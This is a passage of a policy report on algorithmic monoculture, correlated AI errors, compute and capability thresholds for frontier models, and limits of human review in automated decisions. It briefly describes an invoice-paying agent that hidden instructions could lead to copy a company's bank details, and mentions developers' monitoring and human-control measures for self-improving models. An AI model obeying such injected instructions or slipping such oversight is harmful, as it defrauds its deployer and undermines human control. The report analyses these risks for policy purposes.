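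The loss in this example is tiny, and those in the paper's own examples are also small. With three employers and four candidates valued between 0 and 1, each employer gets about 0.551 by sharing the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another case the employers together lose about 4%. The paradox arises only if the employer who hires second does better with a fresh ranking than with the runner-up from the old one, and also benefits when its rival's ranking is less accurate. In one standard ranking model the first condition fails and sharing makes no difference. If the algorithm is much better than the recruiters, both employers gain by sharing it.

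*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when each employer chooses the source of advice that suits it, the people hired are worth on average at least half as much as under the best possible combination of choices. This holds for any number of employers and any number of shared or private sources. (Robert Kleinberg co-wrote this paper, and Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.)

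The proof divides the people whom employers would hire under the best combination into two groups. Rivals have already hired those in the first group, so their value still counts towards the actual total. Those in the second group are still available, and an employer who would have hired one of them could do at least as well on average by switching to the other source. One of the groups must account for at least half of the best total, and no employer can gain by switching, so the actual total is at least half of the best total.

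The result assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every source is at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If sources can be wrong more often than right, the loss has no limit. Even where the result holds, the limit is high enough that employers could lose half the value of their hires. The result also covers only what employers gain, not what happens to the people they turn down.

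### Applicants rejected everywhere

The best evidence about those people comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of real hiring tools presented in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that scores job applicants on how they play online games, covering 4.2 million applications that 3.4 million people made to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The software either recommended an applicant or did not. Each position drew 2,404 applications on average, so employers probably rejected most of the applicants it did not recommend without looking further.

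The researchers measured outcome homogenisation, the extent to which applicants got the same result everywhere, by comparing two rates. Among people who applied to a given number of positions, the observed rate is the share whom the software recommended for none. The baseline is the share the researchers would expect if the decisions were unrelated, which they calculated by multiplying the rejection rates of the positions each person applied for.

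On average the software rejected 41.8% of applications. If decisions were unrelated, about 3% of people who applied to four positions would be rejected from all four at that rate, but the software rejected 10% of them from all four. The study's baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, was also well below the observed rate for every number of applications. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, and the software rejected 4% of them, about 20 people, from all ten. Of all applicants, 84% applied just once.

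Some of the overlap came from how the company designed its system. It reused a person's game results for 330 days, and 42 of its models served more than one employer, so some applicants received the same score from two employers that seemed to be judging them separately.

The observed rate may also exaggerate the overlap. People who find a job stop applying, so those who reach ten applications probably include more people whom employers keep rejecting. A simulation in the same study avoids this problem by using 495 models to score 939 randomly chosen applicants, whether or not they had applied. Every applicant passed at least 52 models, which suggests that nobody was unemployable across the whole system. The simulation then drew models at random from those that each applicant might plausibly have met. Applicants needed 25 positions to bring the chance of rejection by all of them below 0.1%,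 compared with ten if the decisions had been unrelated.

A harder problem is that matching rejections may not be errors, since several employers may turn down the same weak applicant for good reason. The study had no separate measure of how good the applicants were. The researchers compare their results with an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies, and rejections closely matched the baseline. But the economists designed the applications to be equally attractive, so employers had less reason to agree about them. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the overlap comes from sharing a vendor.

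The same records also show that totals across employers can hide harm. US regulators may investigate when a group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the rate of the group selected most often. Across all employers, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 90%, which passes. But 10.6% of the positions the researchers could test failed the standard for Black applicants, and these positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. Checking each position separately would reveal this disparity but miss the applicants who failed everywhere they applied.

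### Different vendors, similar mistakes

An employer might try to escape monoculture by choosing a vendor that its competitors don't use. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, suggest that this may not be enough. They tested over 350 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a four-option question would agree a third of the time.

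Some of this agreement would occur even among unrelated models, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. Models with the same architecture or provider made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither. Replacing an older model with a better one may therefore reduce the number of mistakes while making the remaining ones more alike across the market.

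The 60% can't stand in for *r* in the variance formula because it measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, whereas *r* measures how much an error by one raises the chance of an error by the other. For a rejected applicant, it hardly matters whether two models misread her CV in the same way. Kim and colleagues also simulated how the correlation would affect a hiring market, and the results were consistent with the theory of monoculture.

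Different models can make similar errors because they learned from the same data. *Algorithmic Monoculture*, a 2026 post on the blog elmerdata, reports that a 2022 study by Bommasani and others found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while sharing a foundation model (a general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) had mixed effects. If so, the number of deployers using a given model would be an unreliable guide to how much their errors overlap.

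### The case for sharing a model

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan argue that if 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without whether or not the employers share an algorithm. They add that a candidate rejected by one employer will not necessarily be rejected by all, because once the first employer has hired its top-ranked candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the same list for the next.

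They accept that people fare worse under a shared algorithm if every employer hires anyone who scores above a fixed cut-off. But they argue that such an example relies on the unstated assumption that there are more jobs when the algorithms differ. They also give little weight to passing a first screening, because an applicant who is then turned down by a human recruiter has usually gained little. By that standard, the pymetrics study measures something less important than employment.

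Their second argument concerns groups, such as people of one race or sex. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a single algorithm shuts out a group only if it puts all its members in the bottom ten. 90 different algorithms are far less likely to all do this, but they don't have to for the group to be shut out, because a candidate can miss out with much better rankings. If every employer ranks her second and each has a different favourite, nobody hires her. In the smallest case, with three candidates, two employers and random rankings, each candidate goes without a job a third of the time, whether the employers use the same algorithm or different ones.

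Whether a shared algorithm or a mixture is worse for a group therefore depends on how biased the algorithms are. If every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, sharing one is guaranteed to shut out a group, while a mixture might not. If none has such a bias, sharing one is guaranteed not to shut out any group, while a mixture could still do so by accident. Hedden and Raghavan add that a regulator can find and correct discrimination more easily in one algorithm than in the combined effect of 90.

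They also doubt that sharing an algorithm would leave the same people unemployed year after year. A decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent work, so different people fall to the bottom of its rankings over time. With separate algorithms, a candidate whom two employers both rank second out of three can go unhired even after both reverse their rankings, because she is still second.

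They concede more on the accuracy of hiring, because separate algorithms together draw on more information than one algorithm of the same quality. They propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that combines the scores of many. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble chose the best people, separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm came last. But an ensemble may be impractical, because somebody would have to collect the data and judgements of every employer. They also point out that real algorithms learn from overlapping data and make related errors, so separate algorithms would bring less benefit in practice than in a model that treats them as independent.

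The objection they find most persuasive is that a shared algorithm may stop learning. If it recommends only people who already look good, it gets no data that could correct its mistakes about the others. Separate algorithms make different early mistakes, so between them they try more people. Hiring reduces this problem because employers who share a ranking cannot all hire the top person and have to work their way down. In the simulations, separate algorithms still did better than an ordinary shared one, but an ensemble lost less than either over 200 rounds of hiring. Online platforms also deliberately try some results they expect to be worse.

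### What the defence leaves standing

If the number of jobs is fixed, sharing a model need not raise unemployment. The 50 people whom a shared hiring tool wrongly rejects are not all extra unemployment, because other people fill those jobs. This argument depends on employers filling their vacancies, though. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) studies what happens when employers with the same ranking pursue the same candidates. It finds that hiring can improve drastically if employers allow for each other's choices instead of just following the algorithm.

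A shared ensemble makes fewer errors than a single model, but every organisation that uses it still makes the same ones. Suppose the three lenders replace their shared model with a shared ensemble that wrongly refuses 2% of good applicants instead of 5%. Out of 1,000 good applicants, all three lenders now refuse the same 20 people, whereas three unrelated models with the old error rate would leave almost nobody without a loan. The ensemble is better for each lender and for most applicants, but anyone it misjudges is still refused by all three.

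Hedden and Raghavan extend the fixed-jobs argument to lending, saying that lenders have roughly a fixed amount to lend and that a borrower can't usually take out a second mortgage on the same house. This may be true when money is short and lenders choose the best applicants until it runs out. But a lender that judges each applicant against a cut-off can refuse someone without lending the money to anybody else. In the SCHUFA case, banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low, which looks more like a cut-off than a competition for a fixed sum. If lenders use cut-offs, the three lenders' 50 wrong refusals mean that 50 fewer loans are made.

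The argument is weaker still for benefits, which the paper does not discuss. Everyone who meets the conditions for a benefit is normally entitled to it, so wrongly refusing one claimant doesn't free a place for another. If 50 local authorities use one model that misreads irregular incomes, all 50 will refuse the same kind of claimant, and more people will be left without money. Moving to another of the 50 areas would not help them. Robodebt's averaging misread irregular incomes on a national scale.

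Medicine probably resembles benefits more than hiring. If a shared model overlooks a disease in one patient's scan, no other patient receives the diagnosis instead. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to later work, but they accept the general point for film awards. Every jury can choose the same actor, so juries that share a ranking would probably honour fewer people, though competition between the shows might lead them to choose differently.

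Someone setting a threshold across deployers should distinguish decisions where people compete for a fixed number of places from decisions with no fixed number. Where places are fixed, the total number of rejections across deployers mostly reflects how many people wanted them, so the useful measures are how good the selection was and whether the same people keep losing. Where there is no fixed number, each wrong refusal is a separate loss, and adding them up across deployers gives a fair estimate of the harm.

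### Who can see the total

A deployer can't see the combined effect of many organisations using the same model. An employer knows whom it rejected but not whether other employers rejected the same people, and a lender doesn't know how many competitors bought a model that makes the same mistakes as its own. Asking the vendor how many customers it has would help a little, but the answer would not cover similar models from other vendors.

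The developer has much more information. Because pymetrics gave each applicant a single identity across 156 employers, it could have worked out how many people its software rejected everywhere they applied. But developers have little commercial reason to publish such a figure. Bommasani and colleagues' agreement with the company gave them access to the data only until the end of 2025, and they knew of no workable way to get records from other vendors. They also worry that their findings may discourage companies from sharing data.

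Even a willing developer has only some of the relevant information. It may not know what its customers finally decided or which other tools they used, and the maker of a general-purpose model may not even know that a customer is using it to screen tenants or claimants. If rival models make the same mistakes, each developer could correctly report that few people failed checks by several of its own customers, even though many people failed every check they took.

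A regulator could combine several developers' records, but it may currently be collecting the wrong ones. US companies with at least 100 employees report the make-up of their workforce to the federal employment regulator each year. Bommasani and colleagues point out that these reports are aggregated and anonymous, so they can't show whether several employers rejected the same person. The regulator's powers also centre on protected characteristics such as race, sex and age, so they may not cover an applicant whom every employer rejects because of how she plays a game.

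The researchers want regulators to use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, and legislators to consider giving independent researchers access, as the EU does for very large online platforms. Where individuals can't be followed for privacy reasons, they suggest tracking unemployment and the length of job searches, though these would reveal a problem late and give little indication of its cause. A regulator could also give the same test cases to several vendors' models and count how often they fail on the same cases. This would let it estimate *r* before the bad year, without any applicant's records.

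## Thresholds on models compared with thresholds on decisions

A regulator that tests several vendors' models can act before any employer or lender relies on them. Some laws and company policies already apply at that stage, using model-level thresholds on computing power or tested capabilities. These thresholds apply whether customers use the model to write birthday cards or to refuse loans.

### Counting the operations in training

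Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model. The EU's AI Act (current text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (sums on decimal numbers). The model then counts as having "systemic risk", and its developer has extra duties. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10^15 operations a second would pass that threshold in under 12 days. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26, which would take the same chips nearly four months.

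The EU's compute threshold is a proxy for capability, which is harder to measure. The Act targets models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones, according to the definitions on artificialintelligenceact.eu. A developer can therefore contest the presumption that a model above the threshold is covered, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains, and the Commission can designate a model that used less compute.

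Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must consider when it designates a model. The criteria include the model's size, training data and compute (Mishcon de Reya, *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk*), as well as its benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools and number of registered end-users (Mishcon de Reya; artificialintelligenceact.eu). The Commission must also consider the model's reach, and the law presumes a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to the model.

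This is the closest the compute rules come to counting people, but the count covers customers rather than the people their decisions affect. Ten thousand florists who use a model to describe bouquets would meet the figure, while fifty local authorities that use one to decide benefits for 10 million people would not. The Commission might also struggle to designate a weak model for its reach alone, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

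A developer whose model crosses the EU threshold must notify the Commission, as the consultancy EY (2025) explains. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers whose models cross the American threshold have the duties described earlier. None of these laws requires a person to approve anything the model later does.

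Compute is also becoming a less reliable guide to capability. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) attributes this to more efficient training, distillation (training a small model on a larger one's outputs) and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and reward. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, the Act's preamble addresses part of the problem by counting the compute used for fine-tuning and for producing artificial training data. But a developer can still get more capability from the same amount of compute.

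In September 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than to train its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If so, a compute threshold between the two would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one. The European Commission can change the EU threshold as technology develops, but a new figure would have the same weakness.

### Testing what a model can do

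Capability thresholds avoid this problem by measuring the model's abilities directly. The best-known ones are in AI companies' policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical level if it opens a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Those figures are far above the 50 people and $1 billion in the American laws.

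In cybersecurity, a model can reach the High threshold by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It can reach the Critical threshold by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and building ways to exploit them, all without human help.

OpenAI first runs automated tests with threshold scores it has chosen in advance. To estimate what a determined attacker could get from the model, it tests a version that rarely refuses requests and gives it the best available tools. If the scores suggest that the model has reached a capability level, the company may order laboratory studies or bring in outside experts. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who decide. The test scores work like a bright line, but the final classification is a standard because it depends on people's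 judgment of all the evidence.

A model at the High level needs protection against theft during development and, in the weapons and cyber areas, safeguards against misuse before release. A model at the Critical level also needs safeguards during development. The policy calls for OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified what those safeguards must achieve.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company runs early-warning tests so it can prepare before a model reaches a level, and reviews the case for safety before releasing a model that has reached one.

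Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, and one concerns AI that could replace or dramatically speed up large research teams. The fourth depends partly on use, since it covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the tests to change too quickly to fix in advance, so it asks for a strong argument from the evidence instead.

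GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The February 2026 rewrite replaced that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot do alone. It reasons that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace.

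Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can show their own models are safe and Anthropic has not yet matched them. Otherwise, its chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether to continue, and the company publishes a risk report every three to six months.

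People at all three companies therefore make decisions about a model or a group of models. Once OpenAI's leaders have approved a release, customers can use the model millions of times without anyone at OpenAI approving the outcome of any single use.

### The first models over the line

OpenAI's Critical level had its first test in August 2026. On 7 August the company announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached that level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the measures OpenAI then took, partly in response to a separate security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For two weeks OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training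 run on hold. It also cut off risky work from the internet and began monitoring all uses of Astra that involved tools.

If that monitoring finds a probable breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Here a person decides what happens to an individual activity, but only within OpenAI's own research and only after the software raises an alarm.

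OpenAI had to work out much of this after it already had the model. In its 2025 framework, it had expected to update the policy before any model reached Critical, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the company had not yet specified its response to that level. In August 2026 OpenAI was still promising to revise the policy. A threshold is less useful if nobody has decided what to do when a model crosses it.

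OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first model at the Critical level. Two days later, OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed and describes stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. OpenAI also restricted access to the most advanced cyber functions, according to *OpenAI prepares Astra with restricted access to advanced cyber capabilities*. Reaching the highest level changed how OpenAI developed and released the model but did not keep it off the market.

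In October OpenAI released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Terra, which also meets the Critical threshold. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI's example of high-volume work for Terra is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. A model that is among the most dangerous by one measure can therefore be used mainly for clerical work.

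OpenAI has since added a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it reaches the public. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model OpenAI held back because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. That decision depended on more than the model's capability level, since OpenAI had already released two models at Critical.

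Anthropic's research threshold proved harder to judge. One way to meet it is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. If developers would normally achieve a ninefold gain in a year from extra computing power and better methods combined, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain. Anthropic (2026) said in February that confidently ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

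Anthropic told investors in a filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares this filing with the company's other documents. Anthropic based its finding on its overall rate of progress and on models it expects to build. A report dated a day earlier had concluded that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two findings are consistent because the policy allows Anthropic to count expected as well as observed progress.

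METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's figures from the summer and calculated that progress was 1.97 times as fast as normal. In the policy's example, that would be about a 76-fold gain, compared with 81-fold at the threshold of 2, and the danger does not change much between the two. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

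Under Anthropic's policy, meeting this threshold calls for tighter security, closer monitoring of its own AI development and, if the company withholds important information from a public risk report, an outside review. It does not automatically stop development. According to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*, in November Anthropic delayed work on new models by six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay was unrelated to any incident.

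### Five cases

The table compares thresholds on models, on individual decisions (as in Article 22), and on a programme's total effect. The last kind would be new in most places.

| Case | Threshold on the model | Threshold on each decision | Threshold on the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weak model decides benefit claims for 5 million people | Does not apply | Applies, because each refusal has a legal effect | Applies |
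| A strong model drafts letters that staff check and sign | Applies to the developer | Does not apply | Probably does not apply |
| A strong agent pays a company's invoices | Applies to the developer | Applies only to large payments | Applies if the total is large enough |
| A weak model overcharges a million customers by £2 a month | Does not apply | Does not apply | Applies |
| Simple software raises petrol prices by one cent a litre at stations with different owners | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply if each owner's total is small |

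The Robodebt benefits case shows most clearly why a threshold on models cannot replace a threshold on consequences. Robodebt needed no training compute, because it estimated fortnightly income by dividing annual income by 26, and it would have scored zero on a test of cyber skills. A rule that required a human to decide only when a powerful model was involved would have let it send all its debt demands.

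The letters are the opposite case. If the strong model is Terra, OpenAI has to maintain its Critical safeguards, which protect the public from a customer who might use the same model to attack a hospital's computers. These safeguards don't protect the person who receives the letter, who needs little protection in this case. If staff began signing the model's draft refusals without reading them, the letters would become automated decisions, and Article 22 could apply even though the model had not changed.

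The payments agent needs both kinds of threshold. Suppose a company requires a manager's approval for payments above £1,000. If the agent makes 5,000 payments a month, averaging £200 and all below the limit, it spends £1 million a month without approval. A limit on the monthly total would involve a manager, but it would not stop someone from hiding instructions in an invoice to make the agent copy the company's bank details. The developer is better placed to reduce that risk. OpenAI says Terra did well in tests with such malicious instructions.

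Anthropic's threshold for systems with access to sensitive assets very probably doesn't cover this agent, because sabotaging one company's accounts would not make a global catastrophe more likely.

Neither a model-level threshold nor a threshold on each decision covers the overcharged customers. The petrol stations fall under none of the three columns because their software is simple and each owner's share of the extra cost is small. A rule would cover the stations only if it counted the decisions of several owners together.

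### Why put a threshold on the model

Regulators can supervise a few developers more easily than thousands of deployers. In late 2024 only a handful of companies made general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Those companies also have the computing records and test results. Before a training run finishes, and before anyone can use the model to do harm, a developer can work out from its chips and schedule whether the run will pass 10^25 operations.

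Decision-level thresholds also work only if the deployer is willing to follow them. A benefits office can send large decisions to an official, but a criminal who uses a model to break into a power station will not ask anyone to approve the attack. Safeguards in the model are then one of the few protections left. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer builds and how the developer tests them. He runs one of the companies that would have to comply with any resulting rules, so he has an interest in how lawmakers apply the argument, but the argument seems right for this kind of harm.

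If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, others can copy them and nobody can recall every copy. For an irreversible release like this, a threshold that applies beforehand is better than one that applies only after the first bad decision.

### Why capability is not consequence

The main objection is that capability tests measure the wrong thing for most decisions. OpenAI looks for the most a model can do with good tools and a determined user, and treats even that result as a lower bound. A deployer setting a consequence threshold needs to know how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary work. A model's cyber level gives no estimate of this error rate, which is *p* in the earlier formula. Under that formula, checking is worthwhile when the harm per error exceeds *c* / (*p* × *q*).

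Terra stays at the Critical level whichever setting its user chooses, but its error rate changes. On OpenAI's internal set of prompts chosen to cause errors, it failed on 16.7% when using little computation per answer and on 4.3% at its maximum setting. These rates probably overstate its errors on ordinary invoices, but a company that uses Terra to save money may well choose the cheaper, less accurate setting.

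Capability thresholds also leave out harm that builds up gradually. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and if the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and now handles it through rules on how people may use its products, while Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework the same year. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objects that OpenAI's policy applies only to specific, named and measurable dangers. OpenAI could reply that it cannot test a model for a danger it has not defined. Even so, a chatbot that slightly distorts thousands of users' beliefs each day could stay below every threshold.

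Developers also judge their own models. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, but it must announce the change, stay more protective than the competitor and conclude that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully. METR saw Anthropic's unredacted research figures but could not publish some of the evidence, including forecasts for future models, because Anthropic redacted it. Outsiders can therefore read that Anthropic crossed its threshold but cannot check how.

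Common measures might help. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But its chief scientist acknowledges that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's own figures, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

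### Using both

The two kinds of threshold can work together because they place duties on different organisations. A law could require the developer of any model above a capability level to provide spending limits, a record of each action and a way to hold an action until a person approves it. Deployers would have to use these functions whenever the expected effect of a decision or programme passed a consequence threshold. The company with the invoices might let Terra enter data alone, hold every payment to a new account for approval, and require a manager to reauthorise the agent after each £100,000 it spends.

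Anthropic's threshold for sensitive assets suggests how to write a joint test. The threshold combines what a system can do, what it has access to and how far people rely on it. A regulator could keep those three conditions but replace the threshold's global catastrophe with a lesser harm, such as the loss of a city's benefit records. The developer would know what the system can do, and the deployer would know what it has access to and how far people rely on it, so developers would have to publish capability levels in a form a benefits office could use.

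A test that combines capability and consequences should supplement consequence thresholds, not replace them. If a human decision were required only when the model was highly capable and the consequences were large, a weak model that decides 5 million benefit claims would be exempt. It is safer to require a human decision whenever the consequences are large, whatever the model, and to lower that threshold when a highly capable agent has access to things it could damage beyond repair.

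Anthropic may adopt a narrow version of this for its own research. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company told investors it does not currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight, and that it is considering a policy change to keep people in control of that work. If the new policy reserved particular choices for people, such as whether to start a training run, a capability threshold would, unusually, lead to a human decision each time one of those choices arose. The policy would still cover only one company's development work, not its customers' decisions.

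## What human review can handle once the line is crossed

If Anthropic left the decision to start each training run to people, they would make only a few such decisions a year. A benefits office or an insurer may send its staff hundreds of cases a day. Whoever sets a consequence threshold therefore also sets a workload, and people can decide the cases only if there are enough staff to handle them.

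### How many reviewers a threshold needs

The number of reviewers follows from a short sum:

*reviewers needed = cases escalated per day × minutes per proper review ÷ minutes per day that each reviewer has for cases*

Suppose a programme handles 50,000 cases a day, a proper review takes 12 minutes, and each reviewer has six hours a day for cases. Each reviewer can then decide 30 cases a day. The last column of the table shows how much time each case would get if only ten reviewers had to get through everything.

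| Share escalated | Cases a day | Reviewers needed | Time per case with ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50 | 2 | 72 minutes |
| 1% | 500 | 17 | 7 minutes |
| 10% | 5,000 | 167 | 43 seconds |

Twelve minutes a case is a modest allowance. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors spent about nine minutes diagnosing each written case, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, and they had no missing documents to chase. Nevada officials planned to use AI to cut the time for an unemployment benefit ruling from three hours to five minutes, according to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025). At three hours a case, even the 0.1% rate would require 25 reviewers.

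If ten reviewers spend 12 minutes on each case at a 10% rate, they leave 4,700 cases undecided each day, and after a week they are 78 working days behind. To keep up, they would have to decide each case in 43 seconds, which is about long enough to read the software's recommendation and sign it.

Quick checks can still catch mistakes. Suppose 2% of cases are wrong. Ten reviewers who spend 12 minutes on each of 300 cases will see six errors a day, and if they catch half, they correct three. If they glance at all 5,000 cases instead, they will see 100 errors and need to catch only three to do as well. A glance might catch three misplaced decimal points, but not an error that can be found only by calling an employer, such as those caused by Robodebt's income averaging.

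### 1.2 seconds per claim

Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, used software to compare each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments the company accepted for it. Former employees said that doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 of them. Reviewing her claims at 12 minutes each would have occupied about 100 doctors for those two months.

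Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment for routine screenings and does not deny anyone care, because the reviews come after treatment. It also denied that its doctors could refuse payment without examining a case, but would not give details. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the figures in the records counted only refusals. When members sued in California, Cigna called the lawsuit "highly questionable", The Hospitalist reported.

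Before it had this system, Cigna paid many of these claims, which were typically for a few hundred dollars, because having a nurse screen a claim and a doctor review it before refusing could cost as much. Requiring a doctor to review refusals therefore protected even patients whose files no doctor read. Once a doctor could sign a refusal in about a second, refusing became profitable. Cigna's officials estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would turn away 17,800 claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. They expected only 5% of patients to appeal against refusals of this kind.

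Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test that had shown he lacked vitamin D. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency. Van Terheyden then had to go to an outside reviewer, who found in his favour seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor had at least looked at his records, so more time alone would not have corrected the mistake.

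### Why reviewers agree with the software

People tend to accept automated advice even when they have evidence against it, which psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%, and very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Few hospitals would buy a product that was wrong on 30% of scans, so the experiment is better evidence of how readily doctors defer than of how often they would go wrong in practice.

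Experiments with language models suggest the same. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an experiment in which 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to work through six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, and they scored 14 percentage points lower than the others. No group worked without AI, so some of that gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice.

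Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* did include people without AI. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants solved reasoning puzzles with an intuitive but wrong answer. In the first experiment, people with an AI assistant scored 25 percentage points higher than people without one when it was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors. In the third experiment, paying participants for correct answers and telling them immediately whether each answer was right raised the share who rejected faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. An official who wrongly refuses a benefit rarely gets such feedback and may never hear about the mistake.

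Effort also affects whether reviewers correct an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work. Under Nevada's plan, an official who agreed with the software would sign the ruling, while one who disagreed would have to rewrite it, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. The investigation is useful for finding faults in the software, but the arrangement makes agreeing much easier than disagreeing.

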